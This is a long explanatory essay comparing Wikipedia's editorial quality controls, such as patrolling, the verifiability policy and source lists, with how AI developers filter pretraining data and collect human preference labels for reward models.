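# Wikipedia's quality controls as a model for curating AI training data and human feedback

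## How Wikipedia checks its articles and how AI developers check their data

Wikipedia is an online encyclopedia that volunteers write, correct and govern. Anyone can change most of its articles without asking permission, yet search engines, voice assistants and AI developers all use them. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, gather an enormous body of text, train a model to predict it, and then adjust the model using people's judgements of its answers. Both Wikipedia and AI developers have to separate good material from bad in quantities that no editor could read. Wikipedia's volunteers do this in public, under rules they wrote, while AI developers rely mainly on software and pay people where they need human judgement. It is unclear how much of the volunteers' method would work for AI developers.

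Economists and lawyers call Wikipedia's way of working peer production, in which many people make a shared good and choose their own tasks. Benkler (2002), in *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm*, contrasted it with firms, where managers tell people what to do, and markets, where prices guide them. In peer production people decide for themselves what they are suited to, which Benkler considers an advantage because nobody else knows as much about their skills, interests and free time. But people misjudge themselves, so in his account practically every successful project of this kind uses peer review or some statistical method to filter out poor contributions. The work must also divide into pieces, most of them small, and combining them, including quality control, must be cheap. A project that cannot cheaply protect itself from incompetent or malicious contributors will fail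 or come under the control of whoever pays for the cleanup.

### One edit on Wikipedia

When a reader changes the date of a battle in a Wikipedia article, the new version goes live as soon as she saves it. The software adds the edit to a public list of recent changes and to the article's history, which keeps the earlier versions. Editors who follow the article see the change on their watchlists.

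Software also scores edits. A service called ORES did this for English Wikipedia and many other language editions. Wikimedia's Revision Scoring Team, in *Deployment of ORES review tool in English Wikipedia as a beta feature* (2016), described a basic model, built from past damage, that highlighted suspicious edits in the lists volunteers already used. The team told editors to be sceptical of the predictions and said that the tool could not replace them. It was useful because it saved time. Kuo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Wikibench*, cite an estimate that reviewing the 290,000 edits made each day across all language editions would take 483 hours, and that a damage-detecting model cuts the load by 90%. The 483 hours work out at about six seconds an edit, which is enough time to spot an obscenity but far too little to check a fact in a book.

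Volunteers called patrollers then watch new edits as they arrive. A patroller may leave the new date alone, improve it, or revert it, which restores the previous text. Bots revert some of the crudest vandalism before any person sees it. Wikipedia's software tags reverted edits, but *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship* (2026) points out that the tag does not record who reverted the edit or when.

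If the reader thinks she was right, she can take the matter to the talk page, the public page attached to the article where editors discuss its content. They are supposed to reach consensus, which on Wikipedia means a decision that comes from weighing arguments under the site's policies and not from counting votes alone. Three core content policies set the terms:

- Verifiability: a reader must be able to check that what an article states comes from a reliable published source.
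- No original research: editors may report what published sources directly support, but may not combine sources to advance a conclusion of their own.
- Neutral point of view: an article must represent the significant published views on its subject fairly and in rough proportion to their prominence.

Wikipedia's no original research policy presents the three policies as a set that determines what material an article may contain. Under the verifiability policy, the person who adds or restores the date of the battle must provide a source for it, even if she is certain the date is correct.

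Most disputes go no further. If two editors remain deadlocked, they can ask for a third opinion or open a request for comment, which a bot sends to uninvolved editors. If someone keeps reverting or becomes abusive, the dispute is treated as a conduct problem and goes to the administrators, trusted users whom the community elects and who can delete articles and block people from editing. The last resort on English Wikipedia is the Arbitration Committee, a panel of editors whose decisions bind the parties. The committee rules on editors' conduct, and no higher body settles questions of fact such as when the battle took place.

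Wikipedia relies on relatively few volunteers. PEN America reports more than 265,000 contributors worldwide, but the number on the English edition has held fairly steady at about 40,000 since 2010, according to Ryan McGrady, a researcher and longtime editor, in *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia's Volunteers* (The Conversation, 2026). The English edition has slightly more than 800 administrators, down from almost 1,800 in 2011. McGrady could study all 20 million blocks of the past two decades because a public log records nearly every administrative action. An outsider would struggle to study the decisions that shape a commercial AI model in the same way.

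### One web page on its way into a training corpus

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns by predicting text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The text it learns from is called the pretraining corpus, and most of it usually comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The archive held around 250 billion pages in late 2023 and was growing by three to five billion a month, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024). *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) reports that Common Crawl supplied 85.3% of Dolma, an openly published corpus of three trillion tokens.

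*JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, describes a fairly typical route that a hobbyist's web page about the same battle might take into training data. After a crawler stores the raw page, an extraction program separates the main text from the menus, boilerplate and markup. Filters then drop pages from known malicious domains, pages that are not confidently identified as English or Chinese, and pages full of repetition, while a separate classifier looks for sensitive content. Next, deduplication software compares compact fingerprints of the documents and discards near-copies, so that a text posted on a thousand sites does not count a thousand times. Finally, two models that the developers fine-tuned to judge quality score the remaining documents, and only those in the high-quality class go into the corpus.

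Other developers arrange the steps differently. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a pipeline that starts from 99 snapshots of the web, cleans documents line by line, removes personal information, and discards exact copies before global deduplication to save computing time. The hobbyist has no part in this process. She does not learn whether her page was included, and if a filter removed it by mistake, she has no talk page where she can object.

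Albalak and colleagues describe what all such filters have in common. A utility function *v* assigns each document *x* a number, and a selection rule uses that number to decide whether to keep the document. In one of their examples, *v*(*x*) is the likelihood that *x* is a Wikipedia article; a rule might then keep *x* only if *v*(*x*) > 0.9. A small model that produces such scores is a quality classifier, and the documents given to it as examples of good text are its reference set. Developers can also select by rank, which keeps a fixed share of the pages regardless of the overall quality of the crawl. The web portion of the corpus for OLMo 2, an open model, consists of the top 10% of already filtered pages by classifier score, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026).

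Wikipedia and AI developers define quality differently. In the survey's formal definition, data selection reduces a raw dataset to a smaller one so that a model trained on it does as well as possible on some objective, such as accuracy on a set of tests. On Wikipedia, a sentence is acceptable if a reader can trace it to a reliable source. The classifier could accept the hobbyist's page with a wrong date in it and reject a correct page written in clumsy prose.

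### One preference label on its way into a reward model

A pretrained model can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions the way its user would like. Developers therefore collect human feedback by asking people to write example answers, rate answers or compare them.

The developer writes guidelines on what makes an answer better, for instance that accuracy matters more than length. An annotator, usually a crowd worker, contractor or employee, sees a prompt with two answers and picks one. This choice is called a preference label, though the annotator has less discretion than the word "preference" suggests. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that such rankings become the "human preferences" that guide a model's training, but that project managers or clients often choose which values take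 priority.

To check the work, the developer can give the same pair to several annotators and see how often they agree. Agreement may be low because somebody was careless, the guidelines are vague, or reasonable people differ, and the developer cannot tell which from the agreement rate alone. The developer then combines the labels, often by majority vote. Kuo and colleagues object that methods for dealing with disagreement mostly start once the labels are in, when the annotators can no longer talk to each other.

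The labels finally train a reward model, which learns to score answers in place of a person. In the standard set-up the model gives each answer a number *r*, and the difference between two numbers stands for the probability that a person would prefer A to B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

Equal scores mean a probability of one half, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the labels. Suppose two of three annotators chose A. If the developer keeps all three labels, the best fit is a probability of two thirds, or a lead of about 0.69. If the developer reduces them to a single majority label, training on that label alone would widen the lead as far as possible, as it would after a unanimous vote. The developer then trains the language model to give answers that score highly, and the reward model scores vast numbers of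 answers that no annotator saw.

### Text, example, procedure

Wikipedia can enter this process in three ways, the simplest being as training text. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks make up one of the seven components of OLMo 2's corpus. McGrady says developers tend to give clean, reasonably reliable sources such as Wikipedia more weight than the rest of the web.

Developers can also use Wikipedia's articles, or pages that those articles cite, as examples of good text. They put these examples in the reference set of a quality classifier, then use the classifier to find similar text elsewhere.

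Developers can also imitate Wikipedia's procedure, as Wikibench, a system built by Kuo and colleagues, does. Wikipedia editors choose an edit worth including in a dataset, each label it according to their own first judgement, discuss it, and agree on a shared "primary" label, while the individual labels remain on record. The datasets are for testing AI tools, but the steps would be the same for training data. Wikipedia's existing system, ORES, used labels from an external site, Wikilabels, where volunteers worked much as paid annotators do: each edit went to a single volunteer, who had no means of discussing it with anyone.

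The main question is whether Wikipedia's procedure is worth imitating, and results on Wikipedia as training text or as an example of good writing do not settle it. If a model improves after training on Wikipedia articles, that is a reason to include the articles, but it does not show whether annotators would produce better labels if they could see each other's reasons, contest the guidelines or pick their own tasks. Results from filters are even less relevant, since a classifier trained to recognise encyclopedic prose takes only the finished text as input, without the talk page argument that produced it. Encyclopedia articles might also turn out to be poor models for a chatbot's conversation, while open discussion could still be a good way of deciding which of two answers is better.

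### Publishing first, or fixing the data first

Nupedia, Wikipedia's predecessor, required credentialed academics to review each article before publication, and after two years it had 24 complete articles, according to the University of New Mexico's *Wikipedia and the Wisdom of the Crowd*. Wikipedia instead published articles first and let readers and other editors find the mistakes afterwards. That is still the rule for most articles, but some editions have used an extension called Flagged Revisions, which can hold an edit back from ordinary readers until a reviewer approves it. Tran, Take and colleagues studied the archived discussions about the extension and interviewed seven people. They describe how hard it is to introduce such a change where the moderators are volunteers, because it alters their workload and what they get out of the work.

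A training run cannot rely on continuous correction as Wikipedia does, because it needs a fixed dataset. *From Tokens To Agents* notes that every model has a knowledge cutoff. The pipeline in *JoyAI-LLM Flash*, for example, took in web pages only up to October 2025. If someone vandalises a Wikipedia article at noon and a patroller reverts it at one, the vandalism misleads readers for an hour. But if a developer takes a snapshot at half past twelve, the vandalised version enters the corpus, and the revert does not remove it.

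Developers also revise their data, but they do it release by release. OLMo 2 took its Wikipedia text from version 1.7 of Dolma. For the next generation, the developers assembled a new collection, Dolma 3, whose main pretraining mix contains 5.9 trillion tokens. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a further training stage on 100 billion tokens that combine the best of that text with material for particular tasks. Developers can revise preference data in the same way, by discarding a bad batch of labels, collecting new ones and retraining the reward model. These revisions don't change a model already in use unless the developer trains it further. When a user asks about the battle, a search tool can get around the cutoff for that answer by fetching a newer page, but the old date remains in the model.

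## The verifiability rule: checking claims against published sources

Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, a claim such as the date of a battle may stay in an article if a reader could look it up in a reliable published source. The policy applies to everything in an article, including lists and captions. Editors must add an inline citation, a note attached to a particular passage, only for quotations and for material that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge. The cited source must directly support the passage.

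A verifiable statement can still be false, because reliable publishers make mistakes. A citation also doesn't guarantee that a statement is verifiable, since the cited source may not contain the statement or may be unreliable, such as a website that copies rumours. The number of footnotes in an article is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy, or even of whether its editors followed the rule.

Wikipedia's verifiability policy used to set the threshold for inclusion as "verifiability, not truth". *Verifiability, and truth*, an essay by Wikipedia contributors, says this meant that a reliable source must already have published the material, and that editors could not add their own views just because they believed them. The Wikipedian's *Verifiability and Truth* answers a critic by quoting the older policy text, which made the test whether readers can check a statement, regardless of what editors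 think of it. People misused the phrase. In *Verifiability/Archive 44* (2010), an archived talk page about the policy, someone complained that an editor was using it to defend an urban legend. Another editor replied that a statement from a reliable source could remain even if editors knew it to be untrue. The contributors' essay, which is only advice, is stricter and holds that verifiable text must also fit the known facts.

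The verifiability rule lets people check articles on subjects they know nothing about. Without it, an editor would need to know the period to decide when a battle took place, and since editors can be anonymous, the others would have to take her expertise on trust. With the rule, she only needs to check whether a given page of a book dates the battle to 1644, and anyone who doubts her can read the same page. Wikipedia still depends on experts, in this case the historians who wrote the book. A paid annotator could benefit in the same way, because she can check whether a page supports a sentence by reading carefully, though she may not know enough to judge whether an answer is accurate.

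Checking a sentence against a source is harder when the sentence makes several claims. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Exploration of automated verifiability checks*, a public log of work on citation-checking software, discusses a sentence that calls Soundgarden one of the first grunge bands to join a major label when it signed to A&M Records in 1989. A Wikimedia researcher counted four claims in it: the signing, the year, A&M's status as a major label, and the band's place among the first grunge bands to join one. A source might support only three of them. The first fifty sentences in the researcher's sample averaged 4.5 claims each. The researcher suspects that many editors would accept a source for the signing and leave the minor details to other sources, whereas a program that tests every claim could reject much of the sentence.

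### Deciding which sources count

Editors judge a source by who published it and what they want to cite it for, so a site may be acceptable for one subject but not for another. Since 2018, editors of the English edition have recorded the outcomes of recurring arguments about sources in a public "perennial sources" list. Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia*, counted 356 web domains on it in September 2021. The ratings, from best to worst, are generally reliable, no consensus, generally unreliable, deprecated and blacklisted. Editors may use a generally unreliable source where the context justifies it, but they are not supposed to use the 36 deprecated or 18 blacklisted domains.

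The list seems to change what editors do. In the year after they deprecated or blacklisted a source, the median citation to it lasted less than a third as long as in the year before. The share of articles citing any of these 54 domains fell from 0.95% before the list existed to 0.17% in March 2022. Over the same period, the share citing any of 791 domains on an outside list of dubious news sites stayed at 0.65%, so editors had not simply become stricter about everything. Still, sources get onto the list because editors are already arguing about them, and editors would probably have removed some of those citations anyway.

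A source's standing can also change after an editor cites it. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, 2025) examined citations to scientific papers that journals had retracted. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* puts the number of citations at 1,181. Editors had added just over half of them before the retraction and another fifth afterwards without warning readers. Just over a quarter noted the retraction. The citations tended to stay for years. A developer with a list of trusted sources would also have to keep rechecking them. So would a developer who uses the pages Wikipedia cites as examples of good text, because an editor who cites a page vouches for it only on one point at one time.

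### What audits of the citations have found

Baigutanova and colleagues also measured how many citations are missing. They used a classifier that grew out of *Citation Needed* (2019), an earlier study of why sentences need sources, to pick out sentences that call for a citation, for instance because they contain statistics. If *P* is the set of those sentences in an article, and *c* is 1 for a sentence with an inline citation and 0 for one without, the missing share is

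RN = 1 − (1/|*P*|) Σ *c*

The share of sentences that needed a citation but lacked one fell by about 20 percentage points between 2010 and 2020, both in 20,000 random articles and in the 10,000 most viewed. By 2020, more than 60% of the sentences that needed a citation had one. The true coverage is probably higher, because editors often put one citation for a whole paragraph at its end, and the measure counts the earlier sentences as uncited. Mathematics and physics articles did poorly, perhaps because they rely on formulas rather than footnotes.

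New editors seemed to learn from experienced ones. In the random sample, edits by novices who had never worked on an article on the same day as an experienced editor raised the missing share by 2.5 points on average, compared with 1.2 points for similar novices who had done so at least once. The comparison matched edits on size, topic and prior quality, but it cannot rule out that keener novices are drawn to busier articles.

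These figures do not measure whether the sources support the sentences, as Baigutanova and colleagues point out. Walden, Ricci and colleagues tested that on biographies in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2026). About 30% of the claims they examined in the body of the articles had no support in the cited sources they could open, and about 22% of the claims in the introductions had no support in the rest of the article. The 2025 version of the study, which covered 1,485 people, explains the method. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, split sentences into small claims and rated each against its source. The researchers left out printed and paywalled sources, and they warn that other subjects may differ from biographies, which they chose for their many plain, uncontroversial facts.

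Many of the claims in that 30% will be true but missing from the source beside them, so the figure is not an error rate. It may also not be typical. According to the Phabricator log, the Wikimedia researcher checked 51 new citations by people with fewer than ten edits and judged that about 30% fully supported the text, 25% partly supported it and 25% did not. Most of the others led to foreign-language pages or pages the researcher could not read. But a volunteer who had built a checking tool found a much lower rate of unsupported claims in a separate sample, and both the volunteer and the researcher think that sample is closer to Wikipedia as a whole.

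*Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI* (Petroni, Broscheit and colleagues, 2022) reports a higher figure. It describes SIDE, a system that finds weak citations and suggests better ones, and reports that the cited source contained no evidence for the claim more than 40% of the time. That figure applies only to 136 citations that SIDE had ranked below an alternative and in which crowd workers had already found no evidence, not to Wikipedia as a whole. In 30% of these cases, the source did fully support the claim, but the crowd workers, who had seen only one passage from each source, chosen by software, had missed it.

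SIDE was nevertheless good at identifying weak citations. Forty-three Wikipedia users compared citations that SIDE had scored poorly with the replacements it suggested, without knowing which was which. They chose the existing citation in only 16% of cases and SIDE's suggestion in 26%, and often rejected both.

The two studies also measured how well people agree when they compare a claim with a source. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, Petroni's crowd workers reached 0.11 when judging how much evidence a passage contained. Three members of Walden's team, using instructions they had designed themselves, reached 0.54. The rule therefore does not make every reader a dependable checker, but a disagreement about a page is easier to investigate than one about an expert's opinion.

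### Which feedback tasks the rule fits

A checker needs a claim that can be separated from the rest of the text, a source that other people can consult, and the access and time to read it. On Wikipedia, checkers often lack access and time. Baigutanova and colleagues cite an estimate that readers click on a citation in only 0.3% of page visits, which leaves nearly all the checking to editors. The work is hard to automate because almost half of the new citations in the Phabricator sample lacked a web address, blocked automated access or were otherwise unreadable to a program. Annotators would face the same obstacles, and some feedback tasks have no source to check.

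If a chatbot explains when and why a battle took place, an annotator can split the answer into claims, look each one up and record where she found it. Otherwise she has to rely on memory and impression, and *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) cites evidence that people judge how many errors an answer contains partly by how assertive it sounds. In the study's own experiments on long answers, every AI annotator agreed with the correct labels more often when it had a fact-checking tool, and the AI annotators with the tool did better than the human annotators. Checking this way takes time, because a long answer may contain dozens of claims.

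An annotator can cite a source for the date of a battle in a poem, and can count the lines if the user asked for a sonnet, but no publication can establish which of two poems is better. As *Users as Annotators* (2025) observes, preference data often has no correct label. People's reports of their own preferences can also be unreliable. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and repeated the task three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The researchers therefore tested their models only on pairs where people had found one answer much better, since those judgements were more stable. Repeating the question was a sensible check here because no source could be cited for these preferences.

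Suppose an annotator is judging answers under a written safety policy that forbids instructions for building weapons, and one answer explains how seventeenth-century gunners cast a cannon. The annotator can quote the clause and the passage, and a colleague can confirm that both exist, but whether the clause covers an antique cannon is a matter of interpretation. Wikipedia's checkers meet a mild version of this problem, as when the Wikimedia researcher was unsure whether a source that gives a few examples supports a claim about "many". If the developer keeps the policy private, other staff may be able to check the label, but outsiders cannot. Confirming that a clause was applied correctly also doesn't show that the clause is a good one.

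When an answer includes a program that someone can run, a test is better than a published source because it gives direct evidence of what the program does. Developers use such checks to train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training favours those that score well. They call the scores "verifiable rewards", meaning that software compares the answer with a known result or runs a set of tests, not that a published source supports it as on Wikipedia. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that the method depends on a correct answer that software can check. Tests also cover only the cases somebody thought to include, and they don't show whether another programmer could understand the code.

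### Annotators who judged quotations

OpenAI and DeepMind both made early attempts at source-based feedback on factual answers. In *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues), OpenAI had a model collect references as it browsed the web so that people could judge its accuracy more easily. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), DeepMind trained a model called GopherCite to back each answer with a quotation from a page returned by Google Search. Software could force the quotation to match the page word for word, leaving people to judge whether it supported the answer.

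Raters saw a question and two answers, each with its quotation and the title of the page. They marked whether each answer was plausible (a reasonable reply to the question) and whether it was supported (the quotation convinced them that the whole answer was true). Then they chose the answer they preferred. Under the instructions, they had to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false. According to the 2010 reply on Wikipedia's talk page, by contrast, an editor's own knowledge was no reason to remove a sourced statement.

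The researchers recruited raters in Britain who spoke English as their first language and had at least an undergraduate degree. In the first screening, 100 of them rated 20 comparisons that the researchers had already rated, and only 24 reached the 85% agreement required to continue. That requirement covered overall preference as well as whether the quotations supported the answers, so some of those who failed may have read the quotations correctly but preferred different answers.

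The team trained a reward model on 33,242 rated pairs and used it to pick the best of many candidate answers. Raters found GopherCite's answers both supported and plausible for 80% of 115 short factual questions, close to the 83.5% for human answers with human-selected evidence. On 121 questions that called for longer explanations, the figure was 67%. When the system declined to answer the roughly 30% of questions with the lowest reward scores, the results rose to about 90% on the short questions and 80% on the longer ones.

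But Menick and colleagues warned that "not all claims supported by evidence are true". They tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Raters judged 59.3% of its answers supported and plausible, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that firemen burn them, and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

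The researchers partly attributed this to their training data, which did not cover cases such as satire and fiction, so the problem had not come up when they checked the quality of the ratings. The rest is harder to fix. If nobody has published a page explaining that Red Bull does not make wings grow, a model that must quote something cannot easily give the true answer. A short quotation also would not establish that no American president was ever an AI researcher, since a checker would need to know the occupations of all of them. An accurate quotation can still mislead, for example when it comes from a study that later ones failed to reproduce. Wikipedia has an advantage here because an editor can add the later studies to the article, whereas GopherCite's raters saw one quotation and were supposed to consult nothing else.

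### Language models as citation checkers

In more recent work, language models often compare claims with their sources. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to write research reports, splits each report into claims and uses a second model to compare each claim with the snippets it cites. Full support earns 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. If a claim has no citation, the second model decides whether it needs one, much as a Wikipedia editor would. The reward combines these judgements with a check that the citations point to snippets the system retrieved. It contains no term for source quality, so it omits Wikipedia's requirement that sources be reliable, which the perennial sources list helps editors apply.

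How much of a claim a source must support also varies. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) also scores claims zero if they need a citation and lack one, but it counts a cited snippet as relevant if the snippet supports "some key points" of the statement. The sentence about Soundgarden could therefore pass with a source that never mentions 1989. Under Wikipedia's policy, an editor who challenged the year could insist on a source for it.

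Other developers include citations in a rubric, a list of criteria for judging answers to a particular question. In *Chaining the Evidence* (2026), a model checks each criterion, and the reward is the share of criteria the answer meets. The training method adds this reward only when the final answer is correct, so a well-cited wrong answer gets none of it. This is a sensible safeguard against the Red Bull problem, but it works only for questions with known answers.

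*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats running a program's tests as the simplest kind of rubric, with a single criterion that the answer either meets or fails. Longer rubrics can combine objective and subjective criteria with different weights, and developers use them where no automatic test exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes one system that draws its criteria from web pages. A rubric separates the claims, as the verifiability rule requires, but it does not supply the sources. An annotator can look up whether an answer "gives the date as 1644", but whether it "explains the causes clearly" is a matter of opinion, whatever weight that criterion has.

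Models' own answers still need this kind of checking. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises a study of seven models in which 50% to 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. Walden's figure for biographies is similar, but the studies used different texts and methods, so they don't show that the model and Wikipedia are equally reliable. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), three newer models answered open biomedical questions. Of their 4,649 citations to real papers, 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it, and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* reports the same fault in chatbot text that people paste into articles.

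### When nobody has published the answer

One objection to using the rule for feedback is that it reproduces the gaps in published sources, which careful checking cannot fix. If nobody has written about how a village celebrates its festival, an annotator who grew up there cannot cite a source for a correct answer about it. A developer who rewards only sourced answers would teach the model to favour published subjects and opinions. Menick and colleagues add that a model may present a majority view as fact, and that no list of trusted sources would cover every claim of interest.

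But annotators who work from memory have gaps too, and theirs are harder to see. When a claim is marked as unsourced, the next person can see what is missing and either look for a source or question whether the claim needs one. If an annotator rejects the festival answer because it sounds odd to her, the label does not record that she was guessing. The rule also need not decide every case. A developer could accept the villager's testimony and mark it as testimony, so that nobody later mistakes it for a published fact.

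This works only if the labels distinguish claims that a source contradicts from claims for which nobody has found a source. Walden and colleagues' scale makes this distinction, since it runs from −1 for refutation to 1 for full support. The reward in *DR Tulu* doesn't, because a true account of the festival and a fabrication would both score zero for support if the cited snippets mentioned neither.

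## Filters that look for text resembling Wikipedia

A pretraining corpus holds trillions of tokens, so nobody can check every sentence against a source. Developers use quality classifiers instead, and for several years many developers used Wikipedia, or pages it cites, as reference examples. If Wikipedia's volunteers had already sorted good text from bad, a classifier might learn the difference and apply it to the rest of the web. But a classifier's score measures only how closely a page resembles the examples, whether or not anyone has checked the page.

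### How a classifier scores a page

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune et al., 2026) describes the standard procedure. The developer takes equal numbers of documents from the reference set and the raw crawl, and software converts each document into a list of numbers. These can be counts of its words and word pairs, or an embedding, which is a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. The developer then fits a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights so that documents from the reference set score close to 1 and documents from the crawl score close to 0. The developer then scores the pages in the crawl and keeps the top fraction *k*, for instance the top 10%.

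The low-quality examples are a random sample of the crawl, so nobody has to label any page as bad. Some of the sampled pages will be excellent. The classifier therefore learns to tell the reference set from the average web page, which is a different task from telling good pages from bad ones.

If the classifier does this as well as possible, the score of a page *x* is

s(x) = p_HQ(x) / (p_HQ(x) + p_LQ(x))

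Here p_HQ(x) is the density of pages like *x* in the reference set, or roughly how common they are there, and p_LQ(x) is their density in the raw crawl. HQ and LQ stand for "high quality" and "low quality".

Suppose the hobbyist's page about the battle has a density of 0.02 in both the reference set and the crawl. It scores 0.02 / 0.04, or 0.5. A page about the mosses of Norway has densities of 0.01 and 0.001, so it scores 0.01 / 0.011, or about 0.91. The moss page is half as typical of the reference set, but it scores higher because pages like it are ten times as common there as in the crawl. The ranking depends only on the ratio of the two densities. A developer who wanted the text most typical of the reference set would rank pages by p_HQ alone, which would put the hobbyist's page above the moss page.

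### From encyclopedia articles to the pages they cite

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, describes a classifier whose positive examples came from Wikipedia, a collection of web books, and WebText, a set of pages that Reddit users had linked to. The negative examples were unfiltered pages from Common Crawl. The developers drew a random number for each page and kept the page if the number was greater than 1 minus its score, rather than using a fixed cutoff. The numbers came from a Pareto distribution, which mostly produces small numbers and occasionally a large one. With their settings, the moss page would have about a 46% chance of getting in and the hobbyist's page less than 3%. Even a page with a score of zero would have about a 1 in 500 chance, because the developers wanted to include some text unlike the positive examples.

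Meta used a filter closer to Wikipedia's own method. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier that separated pages cited as references in Wikipedia from random web pages. Meta discarded every page that the classifier did not put in the cited group. The Common Crawl text that passed this and other filters made up 67% of the training mixture, compared with 4.5% for Wikipedia itself.

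This classifier relied on the editors' choice of sources, which is a better guide than their prose style. Editors pick sources partly for reliability, and the cited pages include writing not found in an encyclopedia, such as news reports and official documents. But editors judge a source largely by who published it, while the classifier could learn only from textual features that cited pages share. It then accepted uncited pages with the same features. A deprecated news site can read very much like a trusted one, since both publish news stories.

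### Wikipedia against other reference sets

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared reference sets directly. Its testbed, DCLM, fixes the model and the training recipe so that differences in results come from the data. The researchers cleaned a pool of web text with simple rules, used each classifier to select the top 10% of it, and trained a model of about seven billion parameters on each selection. They measured the models mainly by CORE, an average over 22 tests, rescaled so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100.

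With Wikipedia as the reference set, the model scored 35.7. A mixture resembling GPT-3's reference set gave 37.5. The best result, 41.0, came from a reference set with no encyclopedia articles. It combined OpenHermes 2.5, a largely synthetic collection of requests and answers, with high-scoring posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Readers' votes determine those scores, so a post can score highly without anyone having checked it.

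The Wikipedia classifier may even have done worse than no classifier. RefinedWeb, a public corpus cleaned with rules alone, scored 36.9 at the same scale, although it was not the exact pool the classifiers filtered. Wikipedia still had some use as a reference. In tests on a smaller model, Li and colleagues kept pages that were easy to predict for a language model trained on Wikipedia, books and scientific papers. This raised CORE from 27.5 to 29.0, while the classifier that used instruction data and Reddit posts reached 30.2.

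Stricter filtering helped the winning classifier, which scored 38.7 when it kept 20% of the pool and 39.8 when it kept 15%. Stricter filtering may not help with every reference set. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) tested looser and stricter versions of a GPT-3-style filter on training sets of equal size, and found that filtering too aggressively could make models worse. It suggested Goodhart's law as the reason, since a rough measure of quality stops working when a filter optimizes for it too strongly.

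Li and colleagues also tested Wikipedia as training text by replacing a third of the web data with a mixture of Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, program code and answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. This raised CORE by 1.4 to 2.2 points for three weakly filtered web corpora but lowered it by 1.2 points, from 31.1 to 29.9, for the best-filtered corpus. One explanation is that the curated text was better than the average page in a weak corpus but no better than the pages a good filter had selected.

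These tests used a 1.4-billion-parameter model, and Wikipedia was only one part of the mixture. When the researchers added only Wikipedia text, filtered with the same classifier, CORE fell from 31.7 to 31.0. They could not properly measure how much scores vary from run to run, so a difference that small might be due to chance. The tests also concentrate on language understanding, so they may undervalue code and scientific papers.

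Later datasets have followed DCLM's choice of examples. *GneissWeb* (2025) reuses DCLM's classifier alongside a second one trained on synthetic text and on pages that a language model had rated as educational. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes extensions to other languages, including separate classifiers for 20 languages and a single classifier for more than 100.

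### Asking people which pages are useful

In an appendix, Li and colleagues tested whether human judgement could identify good training data. They asked 16 AI graduate students and professors, all unpaid, to judge 499 random documents as good or bad for training a language model. The annotators received instructions, a list of the tests used to evaluate the models, and examples such as a noodle recipe (good) and the dial-in details for a church prayer line (bad). Three people judged each document, and their average agreement was 71%.

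The researchers then compared each filter with the majority verdicts by measuring the chance that it scored a document people called good above one they called bad. The word-based classifiers that produced the best and worst models both came out at about 73%. A filter that asked a language model whether each document was suitable agreed with people more often, at about 82%. Yet the model trained on its selection scored only about 28.5 on CORE, while several word-based classifiers led to scores above 31.

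People's impressions of a page thus seem a poor guide to its value as training data. Li and colleagues suspect that human curators would choose too narrow a range of text. Their annotators were volunteers, as Wikipedia editors are, but they judged each document as a whole, did not have to cite anything, and did not settle their disagreements by discussion. Their answers were also harder to check than the date of a battle, because no published source shows whether a noodle recipe will improve a language model, and even experts who train such models have little experience of what one document contributes.

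### Why strict filters drift away from their examples

Nait Saada and colleagues investigated why classifiers work. They trained models of 350 million parameters on text chosen with several reference sets, none of them Wikipedia, and varied the fraction of text that the filter kept. Models trained on more strictly filtered text generally answered more questions correctly on ARC-Easy, a test of school science.

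If the filters worked by finding text like the reference set, the models should also have become better at predicting that set. With most reference sets, they improved at first and then got worse. Under the strictest filters, two of the reference sets produced models that were worse at predicting their own reference set than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl.

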